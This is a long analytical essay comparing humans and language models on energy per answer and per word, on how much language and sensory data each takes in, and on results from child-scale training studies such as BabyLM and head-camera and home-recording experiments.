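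A better defense of Altman's comparison is that a model's training energy can be divided among its users. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Divided among that many people, the energy for a training run the size of Grok 4's comes to 310 watt-hours (Wh) each, or about what a human body uses in three hours. Even if the experiments behind a model multiplied its energy by ten, as OpenAI's 2024 spending would suggest, each user's share would be little more than the energy in a day's food.

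### Energy per answer

Altman's other claim, that AI has caught up with humans on energy per question, is better supported. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares this with Google's 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini models and Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh for a typical GPT-4o query. People still cite an older figure of 3 Wh, which Epoch AI traces to a 2023 estimate by Alex de Vries. That estimate assumed older chips and longer answers than are typical.

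A brain uses 0.34 Wh in 61 seconds, and a whole body uses it in 12. Wong's claim that the brain uses less on simple questions is therefore right only when the answer takes a person under a minute. Wong also counts the phone or laptop on the machine's side, and it can use more energy than the model. A 75-watt laptop uses 1.25 Wh in a minute.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People talk at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. He counted all of the brain's energy use, including what goes to running the body, seeing and hearing, because a person can't switch those off to talk. For the models, he used public measurements of 12 of them running on Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

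A brain uses about 1,200 joules to speak a 200-word reply, nearly the same as an average ChatGPT query. But speech is the most favorable case for people. Tomlinson and colleagues take 300 words an hour as a typical author's pace, and at that speed the brain uses 240 joules per word and the whole body uses 1,200. A 250-word page then takes about 17 Wh of brain energy or 83 Wh of body energy, while a chatbot uses a fraction of a watt-hour. I wouldn't make too much of the exact ratios, since a first draft from a person or a chatbot may need a lot of revision.

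The machine's low figure also depends on how many people it is serving. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory, which uses energy however many users are waiting. Servers therefore process many requests together, in a batch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of loading the parameters and m is the extra energy for each request. With one user, that person pays for all of k. With 32, each pays a thirty-second of it.

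Adolf estimates the energy a model uses when it serves one user instead of many at once. Apple measured its M5 Ultra desktop at about 300 watts peak and 19.69 tokens a second on a model with 27 billion parameters, which is about 15 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is 30 joules per word, five times the brain's 6 and about equal to the whole body's. He calls the 15 joules an upper bound because peak power exceeds average power and Apple ran the model at full precision. Compressing the model to 4-bit numbers might cut the energy three- or fourfold, but the desktop would still use more energy per word than the brain.

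A person can't hold many conversations at once, as a chip can through batching, but the brain manages without batching because it keeps its memory where it computes. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of the 170 AI chips he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. The brain also performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule, and most of the chips fall below that range. Those that reach the bottom of it mostly use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

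### Longer tasks

Average energy per query is a poor guide to the energy used by the tasks people now give models. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that a single representative figure hides how much energy use varies with request length and how the company runs the model. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, can use hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer requires.

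*TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives these reference values:

| Task | Wh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The last two rows are based on very little data. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, studied his own use of Anthropic's Claude Code, and Hunner (2026) cites his result as about 1,300 Wh a day, or 3.7% of an average American's share of electricity generation. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimated 3,000 Wh a day from another user's logs. The database's 2,150 Wh is exactly halfway between these two figures, so it probably isn't a separate measurement.

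Much of the uncertainty comes from rereading. At each step, an agent sends the model the whole history of the task again, and the server saves work by keeping the earlier calculations in a cache. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that cached text made up 94.8% of the tokens in the coding work it examined. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy a cached token takes. Skeptical Science tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy of an uncached token, which alone moved its estimate for the median session from 250 Wh to 1,200 Wh. Agents can also hand work to other agents whose activity doesn't fully show up in the user's logs.

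Goenka's smartphone comparison holds up much better here. At 12 Wh per phone charge, a chat answer uses about a thirty-fifth of a charge, as Altman said. The median coding session reported by Skeptical Science uses fifty charges.

An agent task of 150 Wh uses as much energy as a person's body does in an hour and a half, or a brain in seven and a half hours. If the task would have taken someone four hours, the agent used less energy than the person's body (400 Wh) but more than the brain (80 Wh). The developer's day of AI use, at 2,150 Wh, is close to the 2,400 Wh the developer's own body uses in 24 hours. So for long tasks, Altman's claim that AI has "caught up" again depends on whether we count the whole body or only the brain, and on how much human work the agent really does.

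The answer also depends on how often attempts fail. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues that engineers should divide the total energy of all attempts by the number of goals an agent achieves. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B ran every goal to completion but achieved only 76% of them, so counting completed runs understated the energy per success by about a quarter. People fail too, but I haven't seen anyone measure their energy per success on the same tasks.

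### Does the person's energy go away?

Tomlinson and colleagues made the best-known comparison of people and machines on a finished piece of work, using carbon emissions rather than energy. They estimated that an AI system emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person for each page of text. For ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, they estimated 2.2 grams of CO2 equivalent per query. This includes 0.38 grams for answering the query and 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served 10 million queries a day.

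"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" estimates a writer's emissions per page by taking a resident's total yearly emissions, 15 tonnes in the US and 1.9 in India, and counting the share for the 50 minutes it takes to write the page. This gives about 1,400 grams for an American and 180 for an Indian. The paper reports a ratio of 1,100 between the American writer's emissions and ChatGPT's, but dividing 1,400 by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams per query gives only about 640. The difference presumably comes from assuming that a query can yield more than a page. The estimates leave out the emissions of the software engineers who built the model and of the writer's parents.

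They also counted the model's training but left out the writer's upbringing, which Altman could fairly complain about. Spreading the 17.5 MWh of a 20-year upbringing over a career of 80,000 working hours adds about 220 Wh to each hour of work, more than twice what the body uses in that hour.

Hardly any of the writer's 1,400 grams depends on the writing. It comes mostly from heating, driving, food and the rest of an American life, which continue if ChatGPT writes the page. This is a more exact form of Landymore's objection. ChatGPT could save only the emissions from the computer, which Tomlinson and colleagues estimate at 27 grams for a laptop over the time it takes to write a page. That is still 12 times ChatGPT's 2.2 grams, but far from 1,100 times. If the writer spends the 50 minutes saved working on the same laptop, even that saving disappears and the query adds to total emissions.

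Olin-Ammentorp's point that the brain's background processes aren't optional is a good reason to count their energy when comparing how efficiently people and machines turn energy into words. But people still use that energy when a machine does the writing, so it can't count as a saving. Tomlinson and colleagues' ratio makes sense as a claim about output, meaning that a society could get many more pages with the same people and slightly more electricity.

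AI may not use less energy overall, because its success may lead to more prompts and more costly models. *Energy per Successful Goal* gives the example of Uber, where the price of a token halved over a year while the number of tokens grew by 450%, so spending nearly tripled. Electricity is a small part of AI's cost compared with chips, however. Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses a few percent of America's electricity, and that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

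## How much data does a person take in?

The data a person takes in is harder to count than the energy they use. Nobody records everything a child hears, reads, sees and touches, and the total depends on how you count. Watching a ball roll across the floor could count as one small fact or as tens of millions of bits. Words are the simplest place to start.

### Words heard and read

The best counts of the speech young children hear come from small recorders worn in a front pocket. The LENA Research Foundation used them to record 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area between 2006 and 2009, usually for one day a month, with children aged two months to four years. Software estimated how many words adults spoke near the child over 12 hours, whether to the child or to someone else. The average was about 12,600 words a day, or 4.6 million a year, at every age after the first few months.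 Families varied a lot. In a separate set of recordings of two- to four-year-olds, the quietest day had about 3,200 words and the most talkative had 45,500.

For older children, researchers have to extrapolate. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated a range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). In round numbers, a child who hears 100,000 words a month, the low end, has heard 6 million by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. A child who hears a million words a month, the high end, has heard 60 million by age 5 and 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which could bring the high-end total to 400 million by age 20. The Denver average of roughly 380,000 words a month falls between his two cases.

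The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is roughly twice the hourly rate in the Denver recordings, though those left out reading, television and other children. He counts each word as one token, when it is often more, but the error is less than a factor of two and hardly matters here.

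Llama 4 Scout's corpus of about 40 trillion tokens is 200,000 times Patel's figure. It is 100,000 times what the heaviest reader in Frank's estimates has taken in by age 20, and 1.3 million times what a 20-year-old at the low end of those estimates has heard. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were 1,500 times Patel's figure, so most of the growth in the ratio has come since GPT-3.

A child's words also come with context that a text corpus lacks. Frank points out that children hear words while looking at or holding what the words refer to, and often hear them in a conversation they are taking part in. The Denver two-year-olds had about 550 back-and-forth exchanges with adults a day. How much a child vocalized and took turns predicted 7% to 16% of the variation in language test scores, so conversation probably matters but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Pretraining gives a model no way to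 get a word explained on request or to check whether its own words were understood.

### From the eye to the brain

Words are a small part of what reaches a child's brain. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran Meta's AI research for 12 years, argues that a young child has already taken in far more data than a language model. He gave the calculation in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A language model then trained on about 1e13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2e13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have 2 million fibers between them and each carries 10 bytes a second, the child's brain receives:

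2 million × 10 bytes/s × 16,000 h × 3,600 s/h ≈ 1.15e15 bytes

That is about 58 times as much as the text.

The weak point is the 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fiber. Each fiber belongs to a ganglion cell, the type of retinal cell that sends signals to the brain. Koch, McLean and colleagues measured how much information these cells send in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006). They placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes and played short films that imitated natural movement, such as the shift in view when an eye jumps from one point to another. They played each film 60 to 100 times. A cell's spikes vary during a film because the picture changes and because of noise. The variation between repeats of the same film is noise, and subtracting it leaves the information about the picture.

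Each ganglion cell in a guinea pig's eye sends an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The eye has 100,000 of these cells, which together send about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about a million, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second, similar to an early Ethernet connection.

LeCun's 80 bits a second is closer to a fiber's maximum, which normal scenes don't reach. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that very strong stimuli can drive the cells to 50 spikes a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits, for a ceiling of 100 bits a second.

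Later measurements support Koch's lower rate. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice, slightly more than in retinas outside the body, so removing the retina from the animal probably doesn't by itself explain the low figure from Koch and colleagues. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, lists rates from about 2 bits a second for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells.

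The table repeats the calculation with 10 bits a second. Both eyes see much the same scene, so the last column assumes that the second eye adds only 20% to the information from the first. The 20% is a guess, but if it is wrong, the answer changes by at most a factor of 1.7. A terabyte (TB) is 1e12 bytes.

| Step | LeCun, age 4 | LeCun's rate, age 12 | Koch's rate, age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibers | 2 million | 2 million | 1.2 million after overlap |
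| Bits per second per fiber | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Bits per second in total | 1.6e8 | 1.6e8 | 1.2e7 |
| Waking seconds | 5.8e7 | 2e8 | 2e8 |
| Visual data | 1,150 TB | 4,000 TB | 300 TB |
| Tokens in the corpus | 1e13 | 4e13 | 4e13 |
| Size of the corpus | 20 TB | 80 TB | 80 TB stored, 20 TB of information |
| Visual data ÷ corpus | 58 | 50 | 4 or 15 |

The last column gives two ratios because text can be measured by the storage it takes up or by the information it contains. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits to store. But English is predictable, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries about 1 bit of information, or about 4 bits for a four-character token. The ratio of 15 is probably fairer, since Koch and colleagues also measured information. If the rate per fiber is anywhere from 2 to 21 bits per second, this ratio ranges from 3 to about 30.

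The true ratio may be lower, because Koch and colleagues added up the cells' information rates as if each cell's signal were independent. They acknowledge that neighboring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene and so send partly redundant signals.

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun said at a conference in Paris in 2026 that a four-year-old has taken in about 1e14 bytes through vision, about the same amount as all the text on the internet. That is a tenth of his 2024 figure for the child, and close to the roughly 86 TB that Koch's rate gives. The headline is therefore stronger than his figures, which are about equal for the child and the internet.

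The other senses add less, though nobody has measured them as carefully. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* estimates hearing at 160,000 bits a second and touch at 4 million. These figures are based on the range of sounds a young person can hear and the number of touch receptors in the body, so they are capacities, like LeCun's 80 bits. Taken at face value, they would raise a child's total by about a third.

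### Why the bits mislead

A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives a lot of bits and learns almost nothing from them. The retina removes repetition only within a small patch over a short time, so it can't filter out the kitchen and faces the child sees every day. Text is repetitive too, as *On the efficiency of human intelligence* argues, since people repeatedly write about the same subjects. But the figure of 4 bits per token already allows for much of that repetition, while the child's 12 million bits a second include every new look at the same wall.

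LeCun's own research makes it hard to rely on the raw count. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains why video is much harder to learn from than text. A model can predict the next word because the list of possible words is finite, but nobody knows how to assign a probability to every possible frame of a video. His solution is to have the model predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore details that no one could predict, such as where each droplet goes when a bottle breaks. If learning from vision works this way, a good learner discards most of the bits that make the child's total so large.

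The comparison also counts what a child sees but only the text a model reads, although many developers, including Meta with Scout, now train on images or video as well. At Koch's rate, everything a 12-year-old has seen amounts to about 55,000 hours of video at 12 million bits a second, roughly the quality of a good film stream. Google, which owns YouTube, has far more video than that. Counting vision on both sides could easily reverse the result, but developers rarely publish how much video they use.

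Whether a child takes in more or less data than a model can also depend on the unit. Patel counts sensory experience in tokens and estimates tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. At 100 billion, Scout's corpus is 400 times larger. To match Koch's rate, each of those sensory tokens would have to represent about 45,000 bits, whereas a text token is stored in 16. That is conceivable, since models that turn pictures into tokens discard most of the detail.

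The estimate depends even more on where the data is measured. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the 6 million cone cells in one eye, which detect color and fine detail, can pass on about 1.6e9 bits a second, but that people act on only about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at 1 bit per character.

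"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" gets similar figures for tasks that aren't limited by finger speed. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The paper's estimates for reading and recognizing objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits a second, so 10 is typical but some tasks go well above it.

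| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12 (bits) | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text (1.6e14 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye | 1.6e9 | 3.2e17 | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at Koch's rate | 1.2e7 | 2.4e15 | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerve, older estimate | 1e6 | 2e14 | about the same |
| Entrance to the visual cortex | 1e4 | 2e12 | an 80th |
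| Behavior | 10 | 2e9 | an 80,000th |

The two middle estimates, the older one for the optic nerve and the one for the visual cortex, come from *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity. LeCun described his 1e15 bytes as information that had reached the visual cortex. At 1e4 bits a second, about 7e10 bytes would reach it by age four, or 16,000 times less.

The optic nerve is the best match for a model's training data, because it is where information enters the part of the nervous system that does most of the learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the behavioral figure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. It is a rate of making choices, and a person could learn from things that never affect a choice at the time.

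Zheng and Meister reject this objection. They cite kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes, which partly reorganized the kittens' visual cortex. Edges normally appear at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only about 40 degrees of them, allowing for head tilt. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are equally simple, because edges are much alike across the visual field, and that a developing visual system therefore learns only a few bits from all that exposure.

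They may be right about edges, but edges take the least learning of any part of vision. A child also learns what hundreds of people look like, how cloth folds, how milk pours and which dogs are friendly, and none of those can be described with a few numbers that hold across the whole visual field. Zheng and Meister concede that learning outside awareness is possible in principle, but say nobody has explained it convincingly. Their ceiling of under 4 gigabytes for a hundred years of learning without sleep therefore depends on an assumption that the evidence from kittens can't settle. The amount of information a child gets from vision lies somewhere between that ceiling and the 300 TB in the first table, a gap of nearly five orders of magnitude.

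### People born without sight

Vision supplies about three-quarters of a child's sensory bits on the rough figures above, and more than 99% on other estimates. If the volume of sensory data explained why people learn so much from so few words, blind people should learn less. Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes humans smart. He cites no studies, but some exist.

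Earlier studies had found that blind people remember words better than sighted people. In *Enhanced verbal abilities in the congenitally blind*, Occelli, Lacey and colleagues (2017) tested whether this advantage was in memory or in language by comparing people blind from birth with sighted people of the same age and education. The blind participants did significantly better on every verbal task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the spatial tasks. In later memory tests, 20 people born blind could also repeat longer strings of letters than sighted people, and their advantage was larger for letters than for meaningless sounds.

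These results count strongly against the idea that general ability rises with the number of bits a person takes in. But matching the groups on education makes the results weaker as a test of development. If blindness makes it harder to finish school, the blind people with as much schooling as the sighted group will be an unusually able group. Lack of vision should also do the least harm on verbal tests.

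Studies of children give a more mixed picture. Psychologists who tested totally blind children in the 1960s found them behind sighted children on perceptual and problem-solving tests, about equal in verbal comprehension and far better at sustained listening. In a recent study of seven children aged three to five with little or no sight, the two who were totally blind did worse on every spatial task than both the other five and sighted children. Two children are too few to establish much, but their results are consistent with the earlier perceptual tests. Pring and Tadic, who reviewed research on children with visual impairments, stress that these children differ from one another much more than sighted children do, which makes any average hard to interpret.

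The results for children and adults are consistent with each other if vision speeds up the learning of particular things, such as where objects are, and other senses and conversation supply much of the same knowledge later. A blind child can learn the shape of a chair by touch and can learn from other people that the sky is blue. The visual stream is therefore largely redundant for general ability. Like a language model, a blind child learns partly from what sighted people have seen and put into words, but the child takes in a few hundred million words at most.

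The half of Patel's argument about deaf people is weaker. He says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but he doesn't count the signs. Sign languages are full languages, and a child whose family signs fluently may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

People who are both deaf and blind would be the strongest test, but the evidence about them is the thinnest. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from the age of six through words spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her case shows that an outstanding mind can develop with almost no visual or auditory data after infancy. But she could see and hear for her first 19 months, and one remarkable person is weak evidence of what is typical. Children who are deafblind from birth are rare,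 and the conditions that cause it, such as rubella during pregnancy, can also damage the brain, so a delay in their development could come from the illness rather than the missing data.

A deafblind child still has touch, which would deliver about 100 TB by age 12 at the blog post's rate of 4 million bits a second. That is more than the 80 TB it takes to store Scout's corpus. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from counting receptors, but it limits what the argument from blindness can prove. People can do without most of their sensory bits, but no one has tested whether they can do without the experience of moving around, handling objects and dealing with other people. Every person in these studies had that experience.

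## What do models learn from a child's share of data?

A blind child learns to talk and reason from at most a few hundred million words, along with whatever the child touches and does. Researchers can limit a model's training data to a child's share and see which abilities it still learns. Since 2023, a yearly competition has limited the number of words, and a few laboratories have each trained a model on the recorded experience of one child.

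### The BabyLM Challenge

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced the BabyLM competition in *Call for Papers*. Entrants train a language model from scratch on either 10 million words (the Strict-Small track) or 100 million (the Strict track). The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares 100 million words to what a child hears up to age 13. At the Denver families' average of 4.6 million words a year, a child would take about 22 years to hear 100 million words and about two years to hear 10 million.

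The organizers supply a corpus that is close to what a child hears, but not the same. The 2025 version has 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time.

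The 2023 winner was ELC-BERT, a network from the University of Oslo in which each layer can draw selectively on earlier layers. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organizers' account of that round, reports that ELC-BERT scored slightly higher on BLiMP than Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, came from the same university and learns to predict the next word and fill in hidden words at the same time.

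| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual people | | 89% |

The table makes the small models look better than they are. BLiMP scores are already close to the maximum, so they can't measure much of what Llama 2 gained from 20,000 times as much text. Models that fill in hidden words also have an advantage, because they see the words on both sides of the gap, while Llama 2 sees only the words before it. On a set of comprehension tasks, after the models got extra training on each task, Llama 2 led by 84% to 78%. Still, most of the grammar that BLiMP tests can evidently be learned from 100 million words, and a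 good part of it from 10 million.

The 2025 BabyLM Challenge used GPT-BERT as the baseline to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did better than the baselines in the Strict-Small track and in a new track for interactive learning. They don't report the same for the Strict track, so progress at 100 million words may have slowed. The winners included a diffusion model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes, and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network.

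BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child encounters, but with far less computation than a child's brain is likely to perform. The 100-million-word version of GPT-BERT that the organizers trained has about 120 million parameters and made 12,330 training steps of 131,072 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens counting repeats. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 1.2e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in 20 minutes. By age 13, the same brain would have performed about 350,000 times as much. Charpentier and colleagues found that entries that used more computation didn't always score higher, but all the entries used very little compared with the brain.

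### What didn't help

The most popular idea in the competition has been curriculum learning, which means ordering the training text from easy to hard, as adults do for children. Its results have been disappointing year after year, and the best entries changed the network's design or the training task instead.

Adding pictures hasn't helped either. One track gives models 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions attached to 2.9 million images. In 2024 no entry beat the organizers' baselines, so the organizers reused those baselines in 2025, and the multimodal models still lagged. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the track's design is partly to blame. The captions describe photographs for adults, and a child doesn't learn what a cup is from millions of unrelated images with captions.

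The interactive track, new in 2025, lets a larger model teach a smaller one. In the organizers' baseline, the small model reads the first half of a passage and writes a continuation. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rewrites the continuation to be more grammatical, coherent and relevant, and the small model trains on the corrected text. Scores were generally lower than in the Strict track, where models only read.

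One interactive entry suggests that feedback can do more. Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories and used reinforcement learning to reward it according to a teacher model's ratings of readability, coherence and creativity. About a million words of this training improved its storytelling as much as 410 million words of extra reading. But the teacher had learned from trillions of words, and its ratings pass on some of what it learned. A human parent has also read a lot, but far less than that.

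The fourth round ran in 2026 alongside the language-technology conference EMNLP. It kept the two English tracks and added one for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one of the entries. Earlier rounds had centered on English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) gives this round's theme as "Going beyond English". Testing other languages matters for any claim about children in general, because a recipe that suits English grammar may not suit a language with different word order or word endings.

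### Where small models fall short

Michael Frank, whose estimates of children's word counts appeared above, told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers start producing recognizable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. He called GPT-2 trained on 30 million words "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

Frank's remark is compatible with the BLiMP scores, because recognizing the better of two sentences is much easier than having something sensible to say. The EWoK benchmark comes closer to testing the second ability. The model chooses which of two sentences fits a situation, for example whether a piano in front of Ali is on his left or his right after he turns left. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-BERT scored 55% after training on 10 million words and 58% after 100 million, while people score about 95%. So after 100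 million words, the model was within a few points of people on grammar but barely better than chance on how objects and people behave.

These models also lack the ability to learn from a prompt. The organizers of the 2025 round wanted to test models by prompting them, because giving each one extra training on every comprehension task takes a lot of computation. They dropped the idea after concluding that in-context learning doesn't develop reliably from so little data. They cite a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever came next will come next again. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears. This is one of the simplest forms of in-context learning, and it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens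 of training. That is 12 to 25 times Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of all the language a person takes in by adulthood.

By contrast, a child who has heard only 10 million words can already learn a new word from a few uses. Most experiments on child-scale data can't measure this ability, because their models don't have it.

More training text doesn't give a model advanced skills if the text covers only elementary material. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large web corpus down to 88 billion tokens that cover only what American schools teach up to fifth grade. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on it, and matching models on unfiltered text. Larger models did better on the elementary material and slightly better on problems that continued directly from it. But size, reinforcement learning and in-context learning made no meaningful difference on problems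 that needed more advanced skills.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods bring out what a model learned in pretraining but don't add to it. The result may not hold for much larger models. If it does, models differ clearly from children, who leave fifth grade with only the fifth-grade curriculum and go on to learn algebra from a teacher and a textbook. LittleLearner had about 440 times as many tokens as Patel estimates for a whole upbringing, so a shortage of words can't explain why it didn't progress further.

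### One child's view

BabyLM models learn from text, which babies don't read. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tried to get closer to a baby's situation in a 2024 study in *Science*. Their data came from a camera that one child wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to PsyPost (2024), the data included 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. These come from 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours.

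The model has one network for frames and another for utterances, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and dissimilar for those from different moments. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball should end up with similar lists. The training data doesn't label which object in a frame a word refers to.

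In the test, the model got a word and four frames from the child's video and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was right about 62% of the time over 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled which frames went with which utterances in the training data, the score fell almost to chance, so the model had learned from the pairing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test.

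Accuracy was much lower, about 35%, but still above chance on clean photographs of objects that the child's video hadn't shown. "Hand" was one of the harder words because most of the frames paired with it came from the beach, and the model confused "hand" with "sand", according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024).

The vocabulary also consisted mainly of things a camera can see, and the model received its words already transcribed and separated, so it never had to find them in a stream of sound. Kidd, a researcher who commented on the study for Science News, called results like these "existence proofs". They show that a learner could begin to work out word meanings by matching what it hears to what it sees, but not that children do it this way.

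The study does challenge the idea that learning a first few nouns requires built-in knowledge about words, since a general-purpose learner learned them from 1% of one child's experience. Researchers have since started to build shared tests to compare models of this kind of learning directly. *EgoBabyVLM* is one, for models that learn from everyday video filmed from the wearer's point of view.

### One child's hearing

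A much larger project at Princeton studies the part that Vong left out, finding words in sound. The researchers put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days (*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, 2026). In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) then trained a separate model, which they call a learning agent, for each of eight children on the speech recorded near that child, between 6 and 27 million words per child. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reports that *Science* published the study in November 2026.

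The agent starts with random parameters. An encoder learns to sort speech into 512 kinds of sound, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and a decoder learns to predict which sound comes next. The researchers count a word as learned when the decoder can confidently predict its sequence of sounds in at least 15 different places. The agent receives the speech in the order the child heard it, day by day. At the end of each day, it receives that day's speech again, mixed with speech from earlier days. The researchers liken this to the way a sleeping brain replays recent events.

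The agent for a child referred to as Coral learned to tell apart 38 of the 39 sounds of English in about 15 months. It missed the "zh" in "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. When Coral was 12 months old, her parents reported that she understood 97 of the 649 words on a standard checklist, and the curve fitted to her agent's progress gave 91. Across the eight children, the agents reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the child on average.

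The match in timing is unsurprising, because the researchers fitted three of the agent's parameters to each child's own vocabulary record. They set the number of updates per hour of speech so that the encoder would be ready by about the age at which the child understood 50 words. They timed the decoder's learning by the age at which the child knew half the checklist. They also chose, from four options, the amount of replay that best fitted the child's progress. The steepness of the curve is a better test, since nobody set it directly, and the agents matched it only in part. They started learning words slightly late and then learned them too fast.

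A word also counts as learned for the child when parents report that the child understands it, but for the agent when it can predict the word's sounds. A system can learn to predict "na" after "bana" from patterns in English speech without learning that a banana is something to eat. The agent's input was also synthetic speech. The researchers transcribed the household recordings and had a speech program read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, without the background noise, overlapping voices or emotion of the originals.

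The most useful results for judging sample efficiency come from changing one thing at a time in the same agent. When Coral's agent got 10% of the daily speech, it learned none of the 649 words on the checklist in 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it did about 90% as well as with all the speech. Replay mattered just as much, since the agent struggled to learn any words with one to five passes over the data and needed about 25 to 30.

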